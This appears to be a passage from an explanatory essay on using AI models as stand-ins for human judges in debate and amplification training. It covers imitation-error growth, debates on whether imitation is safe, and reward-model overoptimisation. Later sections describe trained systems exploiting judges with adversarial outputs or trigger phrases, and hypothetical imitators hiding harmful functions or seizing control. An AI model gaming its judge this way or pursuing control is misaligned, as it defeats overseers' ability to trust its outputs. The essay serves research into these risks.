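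Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The models were told to answer from the assigned belief, ignore their general knowledge, and revise their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stays wrong may be following the first two instructions. So although the experiment shows that prompting a model with a false belief doesn't produce a good imitation of a person who holds one, it doesn't establish that models are harder to persuade.

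The researchers also tried shifting the internal activations of the three small open models towards a persona. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy under any combination of methods. Under the strongest combination, Qwen2.5-7B judges with a false belief were right 30.7% of the time before the debate and 4.1% after it.

Consultancy had almost the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. It lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% among those with a false one. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the model deferred to whichever adviser it heard.

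Human and model judges also differed in how their confidence related to their accuracy. People became more confident as they became more accurate. In a pool of human verdicts given after a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85. Model judges in panels with a person reported an average confidence of 84 to 89 at every stage, even when those with a false belief were right less than a third of the time. In all-model panels, judges were 10 points more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief than in answers that didn't, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. In one setting, Gemma's confidence stayed near 94 while its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4%.

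### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined judges' verdicts, which improved accuracy much more for people than for models. They grouped 216 people, who had judged separately, into 72 groups of three that had read the same debate. The groups' majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with a mix of true and false assigned beliefs, improved from 50.5% to 53.8% by simple vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% by weighted vote, but neither gain was significant. Panels of seven were not reliably better, probably because copies of one model with the same assigned belief tend to make the same errors.

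Letting judges talk to one another before the final decision helped neither people nor identical models. People's accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The accuracy of Claude panels that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The models conformed, much as in the simulated discussions of Chuang and colleagues. In panels of three without a required consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges also gave up right answers more often (25.8%) than wrong ones (17.7%).

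Mixing five different models and giving them demographic personas reversed that last pattern, with discussion raising the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

In a further experiment, one person discussed each debate with two models, one assigned a true belief and the other a false one. Throughout, the gap in accuracy between those with true beliefs and those with false beliefs was 27 to 32 points for people and 62 to 66 points for models. People's accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, but the gain was not significant.

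### Tasks on which models match people

Some models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches that IBM had collected to test its debating system. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and automated methods produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people wrote. Fifteen people had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it made a good opening for its side.

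Sternlicht and colleagues compared models with people by measuring agreement between pairs of human raters, then replacing one member of each pair with a model. Several models agreed with the remaining person as well as the original partner had, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed more. Larger models did better up to a point, but the rankings of speeches by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 were less similar to people's rankings than those of some older models.

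Even the best model judges, which ranked speeches in much the same order as people, gave lower scores, especially to artificial text. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Marking every speech down equally would do little harm in training, but marking down one style of writing would teach debaters to avoid it. The task also differs from judging a debate, because each rater read one speech with no reply.

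Other comparisons at first seem to support the models. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 23 of the 54 models it tested graded answers to questions within the normal range of variation among human graders. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model's choice of the more persuasive argument matched the human majority's choice 72% of the time, while two people chose the same argument only 56% of the time.

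But these last two figures measure different things, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. On average, 65.2% of the people in that study sided with the majority. If the model matches the majority 72% of the time, its chance of agreeing with one person picked at random is roughly:

0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 ≈ 0.57

The model agrees with an individual 57% of the time, about as often as another person does (56%). That is a good result for a model of human judgement.

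He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied this problem in software engineering, where researchers use models to rate code summaries, code readability, and the notes programmers attach to changes. They compared how closely each model matched the pooled human rating with how closely a person left out of the pool matched it. On all three tasks, the best model from the original study did worse overall than the left-out person.

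Some models still seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most, but He and colleagues attributed much of this to how they had selected the items. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagreed, so those raters will necessarily agree poorly with one another on it. An outsider, whose ratings weren't used to select the items, isn't at the same disadvantage. When the researchers put a person in the outsider's role for disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to beat the other people.

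This study also tested newer models than the two debate studies did. The ratings from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently closer to people's than those from the older judges, which included GPT-4 and Mistral Large. Rating code is very different from judging a debate, but the result gives little reason to expect newer models to match human judges merely because they are more capable.

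### What a realistic judge has to reproduce

The debate studies suggest four things to check before using a model in place of human judges.

1. *Starting belief.* The model should begin where people begin, including when they are wrong. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models often fail at this step. Models that reason before answering agreed with statements less than people did on average, and models that answer at once agreed more.

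2. *Response to argument.* The same debate should move the model as far as it moves people, and in the same direction. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had six models imitate individual participants who read messages from their peers. The models changed their beliefs more often than the participants did, but by smaller amounts, and newer models were not always better. The kind of argument matters too. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), purely emotional appeals persuaded people 41.7% of the time and models 24.3%, while appeals that drew on authority or personal expertise worked better on models than on people.

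3. *Confidence.* The model should be sure when people are sure and near 50% when they are torn. People are not perfectly calibrated either. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, on which always saying 50% earns 0.25 and lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A realistic model of someone who has just heard a single adviser would therefore have to be badly overconfident.

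4. *Pattern of error.* The model should fail on the cases where people fail, which is what κ measures. Models can miss errors that people make and also add their own. In the cases used by *Judge AI*, human judges ruled more often for sympathetic defendants, although sympathy had no legal relevance, and the models ignored it. In the debates about unfamiliar science, the small open models favoured whichever argument they read first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns.

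Training a model on human verdicts might teach it all four. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge this way, but its accuracy doesn't show how well it learned to make the same mistakes as people.

### Modelling people's errors on purpose

A proposal from 2025 would collect the data needed for this. Human judges would mark each smaller claim within a debate as true or false and say how confident they were, as well as picking a winner. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception and memory, then measures how well a judge separates true claims from false ones:

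d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who can't tell true from false accepts both equally often and has a d′ of 0.

Suppose one judge accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and another accepts 69% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 1. If half the claims are true, their accuracies are also nearly equal, at 67% and 69%. But about three-quarters of the first judge's mistakes come from believing something false, compared with half of the second's, and a lying debater could fool the first much more easily. A human model fitted only to accuracy, or only to d′, could fail to distinguish the two judges, so it also needs to learn how readily a judge accepts claims, whether true or false.

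The proposal would also add a third model to the debate, trained on Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments used to train Centaur. This model would estimate how likely each claim is to exploit a human bias, such as the tendency to judge the same fact differently when its wording changes. If the risk is high, the system would either withhold the claim or show it to the judge with a warning and ask the judge to reconsider it. To test this, the designers would train one debater on the same data and let it use persuasive tricks.

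The plan came without results, and it depends on whether skill at predicting choices in laboratory tasks carries over to free-form argument. The criticisms of Centaur give some reason to doubt that it does. The model would silence honest debaters who make a true point vividly if it flagged too much, and would falsely reassure judges if it flagged too little.

A model that reproduces human judges' errors is safer to use for flagging claims than for supplying the reward. Even a perfect copy would reward debaters for exploiting those errors, just as human judges would. But the same model could help identify the debates in which human verdicts are least reliable.

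## How imitation errors grow over a sequence of actions

The human predictor H' in amplification makes several decisions in a row, so a poor choice of subquestion affects every later step. The same is true of a model that imitates a person in a game or a conversation. A model judge, by contrast, usually gives one verdict on a finished debate, so a wrong verdict doesn't affect what the judge reads next.

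### One mistake leads to another

Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful person. The person stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings rarely show a car about to leave it. Then the model steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the edge. The view from there is unlike most of the recordings, so the model is more likely to steer wrong again, and the car drifts further.

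Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast such errors can grow. Let T be the number of actions in the task, and let each action cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the imitator chooses differently from the person in a situation that the person reached. Then:

imitator's total cost ≤ person's total cost + εT²

For an error rate of ε = 0.01 over T = 20 actions, the extra loss is at most εT² = 0.01 × 400 = 4. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, it would be εT = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

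T appears squared because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. If an imitator has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and gets every action wrong from then on, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Summing this over all the steps gives the expected number of wrong actions.

| Actions (T) | Isolated mistakes (εT) | Everything wrong after the first mistake | Upper bound (εT²) |
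|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

Doubling the task length from 20 to 40 actions doubles the number of isolated mistakes but multiplies the figure in the third column by 3.7.

The bound describes the worst case, and errors grow more slowly on many tasks. For example, a driver who drifts on a wide, straight road has time to steer back. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that total error grows with the square of T on some problems. Their example is a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before and was trained only with correct earlier items. By their formula, a 1% error rate in training can lead to about 1.9 mistakes in a sequence of 20.

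A good predictor of people can be a poor substitute for them, partly because its own mistakes become part of its input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) reports that imitators that take earlier actions as input often score well on recordings set aside for testing but perform badly when they act for themselves. In a recording, the previous action was the person's and is usually a good guide to the next. When the imitator acts alone, the previous action is its own and may be a mistake, which it then repeats. Centaur's failure to switch slot machines looks like an example. The digital twins of Chuang and colleagues also strayed further from people's opinions when they talked only to one another.

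The 2018 amplification experiments used sequences of 3 to 10 decisions per question, so the bound for a 1% error rate is at most 1. A person working on a real question might ask dozens of subquestions, and at T = 50 the bound for the same error rate is 25. This growth within a sequence is separate from the way errors multiply between levels of the tree.

### Asking people about the imitator's mistakes

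Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The person does the task, and an imitator trains on the recordings.
2. The imitator does the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The person looks at each situation the imitator reached and says what they would have done there.
4. The system adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new imitator on all of it.
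5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designers keep whichever version does best in a final test.

After a round or two, the driving data include views from the edge of the road, with instructions to steer back. The person can take some actions in early rounds so that an inaccurate first imitator doesn't fill the data with situations that later imitators will never encounter. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version of the method, in which the person acts only in the first round, often worked best.

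With DAgger, the bound becomes:

imitator's total cost ≤ person's total cost + uTε + a remainder that does not grow with T

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. For ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the main term is 0.2u. This is 0.2 if a mistake affects only the step on which it happens (u = 1), and 1 if the person needs five steps to recover (u = 5). If a mistake ruins all 20 steps (u = 20), the term is 4, and DAgger has no advantage over plain imitation.

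The figures of 4 and 0.2u are not strictly comparable, because ε measures different things. For plain imitation, it is the error rate in situations the person reached. For DAgger, it is the average error of the best available model in situations the imitators reached, where 1% may be much harder to achieve. The proof for DAgger also assumes that the measure of error is strongly convex (roughly, that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it). Training a large neural network doesn't generally meet this condition.

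DAgger also uses a lot of human time. When each round contains only a few attempts at the task, the guarantee needs on the order of u²T² rounds. For u = 1 and T = 20, that is 400 rounds, ignoring constant factors. With 20 answers in each round, the person gives 8,000 answers, about as many as amplification needed from H for one of its simpler toy problems. Practical runs may need fewer. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game, *Super Mario Bros.* and handwriting recognition, and it did better than earlier methods in both games.

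The 2018 amplification algorithm already includes part of DAgger, because it keeps collecting new transcripts. But H asks all the subquestions in those transcripts, so if H' asks a pointless one, it reaches a state that no transcript contains. Under DAgger, H would see that unfinished transcript and say what to do next. H might find this awkward, because H would never have begun that way and might prefer to start again.

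### When the imitator cannot do what the person does

DAgger won't help an imitator that can't carry out the person's advice. Christiano takes up this problem in *Against mimicry*, where he first gives the case for a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does it. It should never do anything the user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. If the user isn't good enough at the task, the system can copy the user working with AI assistants, as X does in amplification.

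He objects that machines are better than people at some things and worse at others, so exact copying is often impossible, and the closest available copy may be useless. Suppose a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds in 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

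The table compares three ways the robot could behave. It uses the total variation distance, which SimBench used for survey answers, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(robot's probability / person's probability) over the robot's actions. For both measures, a lower value means the robot's behaviour is closer to the person's.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance that robot and person do the same | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
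|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | infinite | 0.95 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 1 |

The person never stacks slowly, so slow success counts as a complete mismatch. The first two measures rank the robot that always fails as the best imitator. The total variation distance gives the top two rows the same score but still ranks the most useful robot last. Ordinary training to predict the recordings has the same fault, because it never rewards actions that don't occur in them, including the slow stacking that the person wants from the robot.

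H' might have a similar problem. People sometimes answer "I don't know", which H' can copy perfectly, while its best attempt at a careful answer may not resemble anything a person would write. Training that rewards close matches could then teach it to say "I don't know" too often. The problem is more serious for X, which has to copy a whole team in one step, and that team gets stronger after each round.

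Christiano thought the sensible response was to reward the system for something other than an exact match, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. HumanLM's training, for example, scored the meaning of a response. But a system that maximises a score may raise it in ways nobody intended, and copying was attractive partly because it avoided this problem.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes changing the person's behaviour instead. Hugh, a person, always completes the task but tries to make his work look like the AI system's. Arthur, the AI system, tries to make his work look like Hugh's. Eva, a second AI system, sees their work and guesses who did what. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, because that is the only successful method Arthur can match. Arthur gets no reward for stacking blocks itself, but he learns to do it because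 Hugh always does and Eva would otherwise tell them apart.

The method can teach Arthur only what Christiano calls the intersection of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, which can be much weaker than either's. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him and Arthur apart, and Christiano expected Hugh to need AI assistance for this. Eva and Arthur have to stay roughly equal in ability, or one of them stops learning. The game also takes a lot of human work, so Christiano proposed running it only occasionally once Arthur is in use.

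One way to make imitation easier in amplification would be to ask people to split questions in a simple, regular way that H' can follow. The hand-written programs used in 2018 already split questions this way. People could probably learn to do the same, but this might lose the finer points of their judgement, which were the reason for consulting them.

### Training with an imitated partner

A few experiments have trained AI systems alongside a model that imitates people, then tested them with real people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and have to make and serve soup without getting in each other's way. They trained a model to imitate these people, then trained one set of AI players with this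 model. Other AI players trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other AI players.

Agents that had never trained with the human model, a simple imitation of human play, did very well together but much worse with the model, because they had learned to expect a partner who played as they did. Agents that had trained with the model did better with it and, by a smaller margin, with real people. The model also sometimes got stuck in the kitchen, which is one of the problems the theory predicts, so the researchers added a rule that made it move at random when this happened.

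DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) studied language as well as movement. In a virtual playroom, one player gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other carries it out or answers. The researchers wanted to train their system in conversation with people but considered this impractical, so a second learned system played the person. They combined copying with a reward for behaviour that another model couldn't distinguish from a person's, much as Arthur earns a reward for fooling Eva. People who watched the systems or played with them preferred those trained with this reward to those that had only copied recorded actions, but even the preferred systems didn't perform as well as people.

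*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of simulated and real users so far. It uses τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on customer service for an airline and a shop, normally with a language model playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, kept the agent the same, and compared the people with 31 simulators. They did not train the agent on either kind of customer, so the study measures how realistic the simulators are, not what training with them would do.

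For each kind of behaviour, such as showing frustration, Zhou and colleagues measured how often it occurred among the people (H) and in the model (M), and calculated:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, if people showed frustration in 20% of conversations and a simulator did so in 5%, the match would be 100 × 10/25 = 40. Averages of these matches give scores for four aspects of behaviour. Two further scores compare how often the agent succeeded on tasks of similar difficulty and how customers rated it afterwards. The overall index is the average of the six scores. The column for people shows how closely separate groups of participants matched one another.

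| Aspect | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3 Haiku | HumanLM-opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87 | 45 | 47 | 22 | 30 |
| How they share information | 98 | 87 | 77 | 56 | 20 |
| Asking for clarification | 88 | 75 | 73 | 72 | 39 |
| Reaction to errors | 94 | 88 | 88 | 57 | 51 |
| Agent's success rate | 92 | 88 | 83 | 86 | 81 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97 | 74 | 72 | 78 | 62 |
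| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 61.8 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest overall among the simulators. The simulators were generally too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would have objected. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

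The simulators were also too generous as judges. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people found the agent by 55% of the rating scale, and overestimated the overall score by 18%. Claude 3 Haiku gave the most realistic ratings, even though it was the least realistic customer of the three general-purpose models in the table. A model can therefore be a fairly good substitute for a person in one role and a poor one in another, so a test of its verdicts is weak evidence of how well it would ask H's subquestions.

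HumanLM-opinion, from the same project as HumanLM, had the lowest overall score in the table. Evidently, training a model on one kind of human behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will imitate another kind realistically, even when the training rewards meaning over style.

The real gap may be larger than these figures suggest. The participants were paid to play customers with assigned problems, and someone who has actually missed a flight might be less patient. An agent trained with the simulators would get little practice with vague or annoyed people. The *Overcooked* result suggests that it would still learn something useful, but that the benefit would look larger in simulation than with real customers.

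### Whether close imitation is safe

An imperfect model of a human gives worse results in a game or a customer service agent. Some researchers have asked whether imitating humans could also make very capable AI systems safe, and how accurate the imitation would have to be.

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, and training a system to act as the group does. Many fast copies of the system might then do enough work to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and the copies would be about as safe as the people. A later version handles unfamiliar situations by letting the people decide whenever the amount the system is expected to learn from their answer exceeds a set threshold. Cohen acknowledged that there is no obvious way to get this kind of uncertainty estimate from ordinary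 neural networks.

Cohen was not persuaded by *Against mimicry*. He argued that a good enough predictor will learn every human behaviour it can, and that failures like the robot's come from too little data or a poor prediction method. He thought that wanting the robot simply to complete the task amounted to wishing for a safe AI of the ordinary kind. His reply is fair if the aim is safety, but a system that supplies training data must also be useful, and his argument doesn't make an imitator useful on tasks where it lacks a person's abilities.

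In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's work because it avoids a problem with training on results. For example, a test can show whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it can't easily rule out that the program also does something else, such as secretly sending mobile phone signals from the computer's memory. If a person wouldn't add such a hidden function when writing the program, an exact imitation of them wouldn't either.

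His worry was about how quickly this protection weakens as the copy becomes less exact, which he thought depends on the kind of error:

- If the system behaves exactly like Christiano but is slightly less intelligent, most of the protection remains.
- If its outputs are merely close to a person's by some numerical measure, a clever system could hide something harmful in the small difference, and the protection disappears quickly.
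- If people can't tell it from a person in conversation, that gives no protection against anything people are unable to detect.

Tests of human models mostly check for the last two kinds of closeness. A high κ or a low total variation distance shows that a model agrees with people on the test questions, but not that the remaining disagreements are harmless.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating people exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar would mistake for his. Another participant in the discussion of Cohen's proposal said that accurate imitation takes extra work because it has to reproduce details of a person that don't matter for the task, so someone might build a dangerous AI of the ordinary kind first. Cohen replied that any system able to take over the world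 would also need a good model of how people think strategically.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid Yudkowsky's problem, but he thought it was implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped to have a more capable overseer inspect how each system reached its decisions, and to search for situations where the system might behave badly. If he is right, the safety of amplification depends on these checks at least as much as on how closely H' matches H.

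Another worry is that an imitator could produce the right actions by a different process. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) pointed out that people's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to imitate them will probably learn to plan, but is unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. For example, a person might think a few years ahead while the model looks ahead without limit. The two could behave alike in every recorded situation and very differently in a new one. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He allowed that small mistakes might be harmless, and that designers could choose models that cannot plan.

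Cohen answered that the recordings should rule out the dangerous possibilities. If people planned without limits in pursuit of some goal, they would sometimes have tried to seize power, and the recordings show no such attempts. Krueger called this a very good argument but remained uncertain. Cohen had in mind an ideal learner that weighs every explanation of the data at once, while Krueger was thinking of neural networks. He suspected that a network might first discover planning in general and only later learn the limits that people place on it, and it could be dangerous in between.

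Cohen and Hutter (2025) extended the defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argued that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor, easily recognised imitation, so a well-trained imitator probably wouldn't do it. They also answered six counterarguments, including Krueger's.

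One of the six arguments starts from the fact that predicting well requires deciding what to think about. Some part of the system might therefore pursue accurate predictions as a goal and try to take control of the world to get them. Cohen and Hutter replied that such a part would have no reason to believe it could affect the outside world. Until the computation ends, its choices change only what happens inside the computer, so the simplest explanation of its experience is that they affect nothing else.

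Cohen and Hutter's main argument is strongest in situations that resemble recorded human life. Nobody in the recordings has total control over humanity, so the recordings can't show directly how such a person would behave. An imitator in that position would be relying on what it had learned from other situations, which is another case of distribution shift. Their conclusion also covers only extinction. An imitator that gives too little weight to distant costs when it compares transit plans would be safe by their standard but would still spoil the training of X.

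The argument covers only systems that do nothing but imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that learn from reward, with the usual penalty for straying from a base model trained by imitation. It shows that the penalty doesn't reliably restrain a capable system when the base model only predicts what a trusted person or system would do. Debate training also combines reward with imitation, because the debaters pursue a reward that the human model supplies. Even if a human model is safe by itself, a system trained with it may not be.

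### Arguments unlike those in the records

A model judge is less exposed to compounding error than H', but it faces distribution shift when the debaters argue in ways that people have rarely seen. It is trained on people's responses to arguments by other people or by earlier AI systems. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people can respond very differently to stronger AI systems.

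Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, conversations with elite debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and conversations with AI moved them by about 12.9 points. A model that had learned only the average effect of an elite debater would have underestimated the AI systems' effect by more than a third. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average, so even a data set of the best human performances would not have included an effect that large.

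In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mostly because they provided more information. Human debaters took around 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was as persuasive as debaters who had spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

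A designer could keep debates closer to the human records by limiting the length of each speech. The limit might discard useful evidence, and it would only address differences in quantity, because a debater might still find a new kind of argument that works in 50 words.

These experiments didn't test a model of human judgement, and unlike in a debate, each person heard from a single persuader with nobody to reply. An opponent of equal ability might cancel out much of the effect, which would leave the learned judge less to predict. This would have to be tested on real people, because a judge trained on older debates has no data on how people would react to new ones.

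## What happens when AI systems are trained to satisfy the model judge

A model judge can agree with people about nearly every ordinary argument and still fail once debaters train against it. Training rewards any argument the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, so the judge's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of its error rate at the end.

### How selection finds the judge's errors

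Write the judge's score for an answer x as the verdict that people would give, plus an error:

score(x) = human verdict(x) + error(x)

The human verdict here is the share of people who would accept the answer. Suppose a system writes 100 answers, each of which half of all people would accept, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors roughly cancel out across the 100 answers, but the top-scoring answer is the one with the largest upward error, which is about 0.25 on average. The judge therefore gives that answer a score of about 0.75, compared with a human verdict of 0.5.

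| Answers to choose from | Average error in the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it tries many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

When the answers differ in quality, selection favours quality as well as error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how the two divide the winner's lead over the average answer. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal curves, the share of the lead that is real is:

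Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If answer quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 0.35 above the average, and half of that lead comes from higher quality. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 0.2, the lead grows to 0.56, but only a fifth of it (0.11) comes from higher quality. The chosen answer is still better than average, so random errors make training less effective without making the system worse.

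Training does real harm when the judge's errors depend on something the system can learn to produce. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge accept anything, and the judge is otherwise perfect. Before training, the judge is wrong about at most one answer in 1,000, and a test on 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing the phrase. But if each round of training doubles the odds that an answer contains the phrase, about half of all answers will contain it after ten rounds, and the judge will accept those answers whether or not they are correct.

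### Three kinds of flaw

The reward for a trick depends only on how much it raises the model judge's probability of siding with the debater. If two tricks raise it equally, training treats them the same way, even if only one of them also works on people.

| Flaw | m | h | What the debaters learn | Would comparing the model's verdicts with people's reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | positive | positive | A trick that also works on people | No, because both make the same mistake |
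| Model-only | positive | zero | Arguments that people would reject | Yes, if people judge recent debates |
| Human-only | zero | positive | Nothing about the trick | Only if a debater happens to use it |

Making the model judge more realistic doesn't remove the flaws it shares with people. Even a perfect model of human judgement would reward the rhetorical tricks that shifted human verdicts in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Exposing such a flaw requires evidence about the right answer.

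Flaws that the model judge has but human judges don't can ruin a training run. They are also the easiest to detect, because people who read a sample of recent debates will disagree with the model's verdicts.

Debaters trained against a model judge don't learn to defend people against flaws in judgement that people have and the model lacks. A debater earns nothing by exploiting such a flaw, and its opponent earns nothing by exposing a trick that never works on the judge. Susceptibility to emotional appeals may be one such flaw, since these appeals persuaded people much more often than they persuaded models in an experiment described earlier. Developers may notice that debaters don't use emotional appeals during training and wrongly conclude that debate protects against them. The weakness appears only when people read the system's arguments or take over as judges.

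Using a second model to check the first has a similar limit, because the two models may share flaws. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained systems against model judges and then had a "gold-standard" model judge score the results. Systems trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict scored well, unlike those trained against judges that don't reason. The high-scoring systems had learned to write adversarial outputs, which are answers that fool a judge, and these also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that relies on model judges. Kenton and colleagues suggested checking results with a stronger model kept out of training, but this would not have caught the problem if the stronger model could be fooled in the same way.

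### Measuring the damage without people

Measuring how training degrades a judge takes far more human labels than most projects can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by this model. Then they optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model's scores. The result was *reward-model overoptimisation*: the true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

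They measured how far the system had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, the measure used earlier for the block-stacking robot. For picking the best of n answers, it is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 3.6 for 100 answers. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed these curves:

Best of n: d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

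Here α is the initial benefit of moving away from the starting point, and β is how quickly the judge's errors reduce that benefit. For best of n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length and keep favouring it after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

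The amount of human data also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on how much a system can improve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this formula, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the KL divergence the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training brings no guaranteed improvement and risks exploiting the judge. Even in the most generous case, p = 1, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the logarithm only from 9.9 to 14.5, which raises the limit on improvement by 21%.

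For a human model, ten thousand human judgements could support most of the improvement that a million could, so the other 990,000 would not allow much more training. Aouad and colleagues found that the formula's shape closely fitted the results of experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The proof assumes that the designers choose the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover fresh human labels on the answers that training produces.

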